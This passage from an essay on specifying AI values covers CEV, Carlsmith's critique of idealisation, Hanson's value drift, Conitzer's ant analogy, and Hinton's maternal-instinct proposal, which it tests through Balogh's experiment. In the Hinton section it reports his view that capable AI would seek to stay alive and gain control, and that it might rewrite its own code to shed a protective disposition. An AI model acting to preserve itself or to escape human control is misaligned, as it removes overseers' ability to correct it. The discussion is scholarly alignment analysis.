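The answer can be unclear in several ways. Yudkowsky calls this *spread* when nobody can predict what a person would want, and *muddle* when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

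CEV combines the wishes of all living humans, and the programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's. When wishes conflict, their strength and clarity matter as well as their number, so the majority doesn't always prevail. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. He also wanted the AI to need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If humanity's distant future selves greatly valued cheesecake for reasons no one today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

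Before he finished the document, Yudkowsky began to doubt that these rules belonged in the first version of the process, since they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct. He meant CEV only as a starting point. Its first task would be to find out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or ask a programmer.

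### Why the process starts from humans

Extrapolation needs a starting point. Extrapolating the pi machine's wishes would only give more digits of pi. Starting from all possible minds wouldn't help either, because for almost any goal there is a possible mind that wants the opposite, and someone would have to decide how much weight each mind gets.

Programmers could write down a few moral principles for an AI to follow, but Yudkowsky argues that this fails because human minds contain too much structure. Suppose that people have 245 separate drives and the programmers manage to copy ten of them. The AI would ignore the other 235, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Principles such as "protect people from harm" seem sufficient only because human listeners already have the emotions needed to interpret them sensibly. The amount of structure in human values makes them a bad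 forecast of what another mind would want, and also makes them hard to write down. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to avoid the difficulty of writing them down by pointing the AI at people and leaving it to work out the details.

A common objection is that most people are too cruel or selfish to serve as a starting point. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who thinks so is judging humanity by a better standard, which also came from a human mind. His reply shows that people can recognise something better than themselves, but not that their better side would prevail when an AI extrapolated their wishes.

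Chimpanzees would have no say at first. Whether they were included later would depend on humanity's extrapolated wishes, and so on human concern for animals. Yudkowsky also rejected giving each person whatever they would want individually. A collective process could choose to do that later, but an individual one would leave nobody able to change the rules. An individual process might also fail babies, since a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult and might develop into something else entirely if the AI followed only the baby's wishes.

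### Choosing how to idealise

Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would still have to define what it means to know more or think better, and different definitions might lead to different futures.

Joe Carlsmith examines this difficulty in *On the limits of idealized values*. He considers the view that a person should value whatever an ideal version of that person would value, and asks which version that is. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, who might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that reflect light in complicated patterns, but can't explain why, except that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. Ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a ridiculous mistake. Ordinary Joe can't tell whether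 galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become as alien to him as a paperclip machine.

CEV favors preventing things over causing them, which would help only partly here. Joe wouldn't receive the mirrors, because he can't understand them, but galaxy Joe would still have considerable power to block the puppies.

Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that reading it would make her an egoist too. If her ideal self has read everything, it is an egoist. To leave the novel out, someone must decide that it corrupts readers instead of enlightening them, and full information can't settle which it does.

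The order in which she learns things could also matter. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love may end up with different values from someone who reads them afterwards, even if both eventually have the same experiences. So the question of what she would want if she knew everything may have several answers.

She could choose the process herself, and CEV partly relies on this when it refers to the people we wish we were. But her current wishes may conflict, and she may be wrong about which process to trust. Letting her ideal self choose is circular, like telling a group to pick its voting system with the best voting system. Her ideal self's approval of the process that produced it isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips might also approve of the brainwashing.

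Carlsmith still sees some use in idealising. Few of his possible ideal selves would want to maximise helium in the universe, and where most of them agree, he might reasonably trust them over his present, ignorant self. But he thinks they have only the authority he chooses to give them. CEV can therefore reduce the number of moral choices an AI developer has to make in advance, but can't remove them all.

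### Whether idealised humans would agree

CEV also requires different people's wishes to at least partly overlap. All humans may share an evolved architecture, but small differences in their values could have large effects if one of them had enormous power.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines near San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another goes the opposite way to Warm Springs. Similarly, people who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering would both give a patient painkillers. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

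Yudkowsky has argued that the future could lose nearly all its value if an AI got just one part of human values wrong. An AI without boredom, for example, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such a future. If a small difference in values makes an AI's ideal world worthless to Yudkowsky, then Carlsmith's friends' ideal world may be worthless to Yudkowsky too. Perhaps they would all agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

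This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes CEV will produce a detailed plan for the future. It matters less for a cautious version that acts only where people agree, because disagreement would mostly make it do less. Egoists would disagree about whose welfare to promote but could still agree on rules that protect each of them from murder.

Carlsmith suggests that the danger has as much to do with power as with values. People can live alongside neighbours without knowing what those neighbours would do as absolute rulers, because laws and other people's power stop any of them from becoming one. He adds that this balance of power protects only those who have some power, so if AI systems held nearly all of it, humans would still need those systems to care about them.

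A reader of the essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad, population growth would be bad too. Yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power. The comparison is reassuring about AI systems of roughly human ability that live within human society, but much less so about a superintelligence that has nothing to gain from people.

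### How far our descendants might drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human values may not predict even what our own descendants will want. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. A mind that understood this goal could pursue it in surroundings where today's evolved desires no longer served it.

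Hanson applies the prediction to both biological and artificial descendants. A world government that controlled who could reproduce wouldn't stop it from coming true, because selection would then favour those best at winning the government's approval. If he is right, a forecast based on today's humans would be as wrong about humans in the distant future as about machines.

The prediction depends on selection continuing for long enough and in a steady enough direction. Hanson accepts that selection might settle in a state where maximising reproduction also serves other values, though he thinks such a state would be hard to maintain. One of his readers pointed out that culture has varied far more widely than genes, and has changed much faster than evolution can explain.

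Hanson's view raises the question of whether it is fair for people to control what AI systems value when they don't try to control what their distant descendants will value. One answer is that both kinds of value drift could be bad. A woman who would hate a future in which everyone cared only about reproduction needn't hate it less because her own descendants brought it about. There is also a difference between changing values for good reasons and losing them because the people who held them had fewer children. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to allow for moral growth, and observed that even many American abolitionists of 1800 would have been shocked by the America of 2000.

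Preventing the drift could be worse than allowing it. Hanson sees no way to prevent it except by stopping or nearly stopping evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. He fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot, and doesn't think the attempt is worth it. A superintelligence that enforced today's values forever would carry the same risk, which is a reason to give it a goal that people could keep revising.

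### Humans who serve ants

Even if humans agreed on what they wanted, a superintelligence might have options that no human could understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem by putting humans in the superintelligence's place. He supposes that ants had somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants conceive of it, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans. The table describes six of his seven cases.

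| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| They carry out tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. | They never study disease, and an epidemic destroys colonies. |
| They maximise their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ants. | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies. |
| They only give the ants information. | They can't explain infection, so the ants can't protect themselves. |
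| They study freely but act only in ways that ants recognise. | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal. |
| They do anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged. | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, and the ants can never leave Earth. |
| They do what the ants would want if they understood everything. | A council decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light. |

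CEV most resembles the last case. The council can't ask the ants about space travel, so it interprets their behaviour, and its members disagree about how to do this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. The council might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would reflect the humans' idea of what is good for ants.

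Adopting a simpler creature's values is therefore coherent as long as the creature's concepts cover the situation. Humans could want ants to have food and safety, just as the pi machine can want digits. When a choice goes beyond anything the ants could think about, humans have to leave it alone or use their own values.

Readers may also find the arrangement undesirable because they pity the humans. Conitzer warns that this sympathy could mislead them, since the humans stand for AI. People who imagine guarding an ant hill picture having to give up their human ambitions, but a mind that had only ever wanted to protect the ants would have given up nothing. Conitzer leaves open whether an AI might deserve freedom for other reasons.

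Unlike the ants, humans can discuss what they would want a more intelligent mind to do when they can't follow its reasoning, and could ask it to leave certain choices alone. Conitzer considers whether people could, with help, understand enough to keep making useful decisions. He sees no good reason to be confident that they could, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can understand. He would feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence if moral realism were true, but notes that the right thing might then be to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with lizards.

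### Copying the motives of mammals

If human values are too complicated to specify, designers could try to copy a simpler part. Sarma and Hay divide human values into the values humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. An AI could start with the mammalian part and learn the rest by observing people and studying their books and films. They thought this would let the AI learn from fewer examples and make fewer dangerous mistakes. For example, a household robot that knew nothing about attachment might cook the family dog because it was nutritious.

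Sarma and Hay's proposal is more convincing as a way for an AI to understand people than as a source of the AI's own motives. Humans are mammals, so an AI that began by assuming they value attachment and play would usually be right. Giving the AI mammalian motives is riskier, because the emotions Sarma and Hay list include anger and territoriality as well as love. Designers would have to choose which emotions to copy, and they would base that choice on human values.

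Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, proposed that developers copy a human motive by giving AI "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument, made at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, that a capable AI would soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control. He expected attempts to keep AI submissive to fail because it would be much smarter than people. He chose maternal instincts because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

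Hinton expects AI to seek control for instrumental reasons, and he wants developers to give it a maternal instinct to care for people. He uses human motives only as a target, since he doesn't predict that intelligence will make AI motherly. He also thinks most AI systems with this instinct wouldn't want to lose it, because they wouldn't want people to die. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people for the same reason. This reasoning works only if caring for people is already one of the AI's final goals.

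The primate studies give the proposal some support, since shared infant care predicted unprompted helping better than brain size did. But evolution directed parental care mainly at relatives, and humans aren't an AI's children. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that parental feelings spill over to helpless animals of other species, even ones that people might otherwise eat. Such feelings can therefore extend beyond a species, but they do so unreliably, since many people who dote on a puppy eat pork. LeCun regards Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, which is to build AI that can act only to achieve set goals within fixed limits, such as not running people over.

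Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, objected to the role humans would have if AI acted as their mother. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby can get milk by crying, but its mother decides where it lives and whom it meets. Most mothers also want their children to become independent, and an AI that copied only the wish to protect might never let people run their own lives. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in short lists of principles. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred building cooperative relationships between humans and AI to trying to instil human values.

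*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that humans act as parents to an AI, controlling it closely at first and giving it more autonomy as it develops. Like any plan to raise an AI as if it were a child, this relies on human drives that the AI may lack.

Hinton admitted in 2025 that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into AI. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reported that he had questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can rewrite its own code.

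*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests a small version of the idea. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network to look after people who ask for water, while the child also earns rewards for its own task. Balogh proves that if neither the child's goal nor the information it receives depends on what happens to these people, the child learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful, so its concern for them has to come from something other than its own reward.

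The child therefore learns a separate score from 0 to 1 for how acceptable each action is. Suppose someone is thirsty, the only water is poisoned, and two steps remain. Handing over the poisoned water scores 0. Carrying on with its own task scores 0.2, because the person will then go without safe water. Replacing the water scores 1, because the child can serve the safe water on the next step. The child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5. If there are none, it may choose only the highest-scoring ones.

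The fixed limit works better than multiplying each action's reward by its score. With multiplication, if helping were worth 3 points and had a score of 1, the child would instead choose a task worth more than 15 points, even if that task's score were 0.2. With the fixed limit, no reward is large enough to make the child neglect someone it could have helped. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes after the mother had left.

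Balogh's world has only 27 kinds of situation for the child to judge, and the experiments didn't test whether a mother can raise a child more capable than herself. The result also depends on the child being unable to change the limit or the rules for updating its scores, so the mechanism is closer to LeCun's fixed limits than to an instinct. Hinton hopes that an AI able to remove its concern for people would choose to keep it, but Balogh has no general result on whether the child would.
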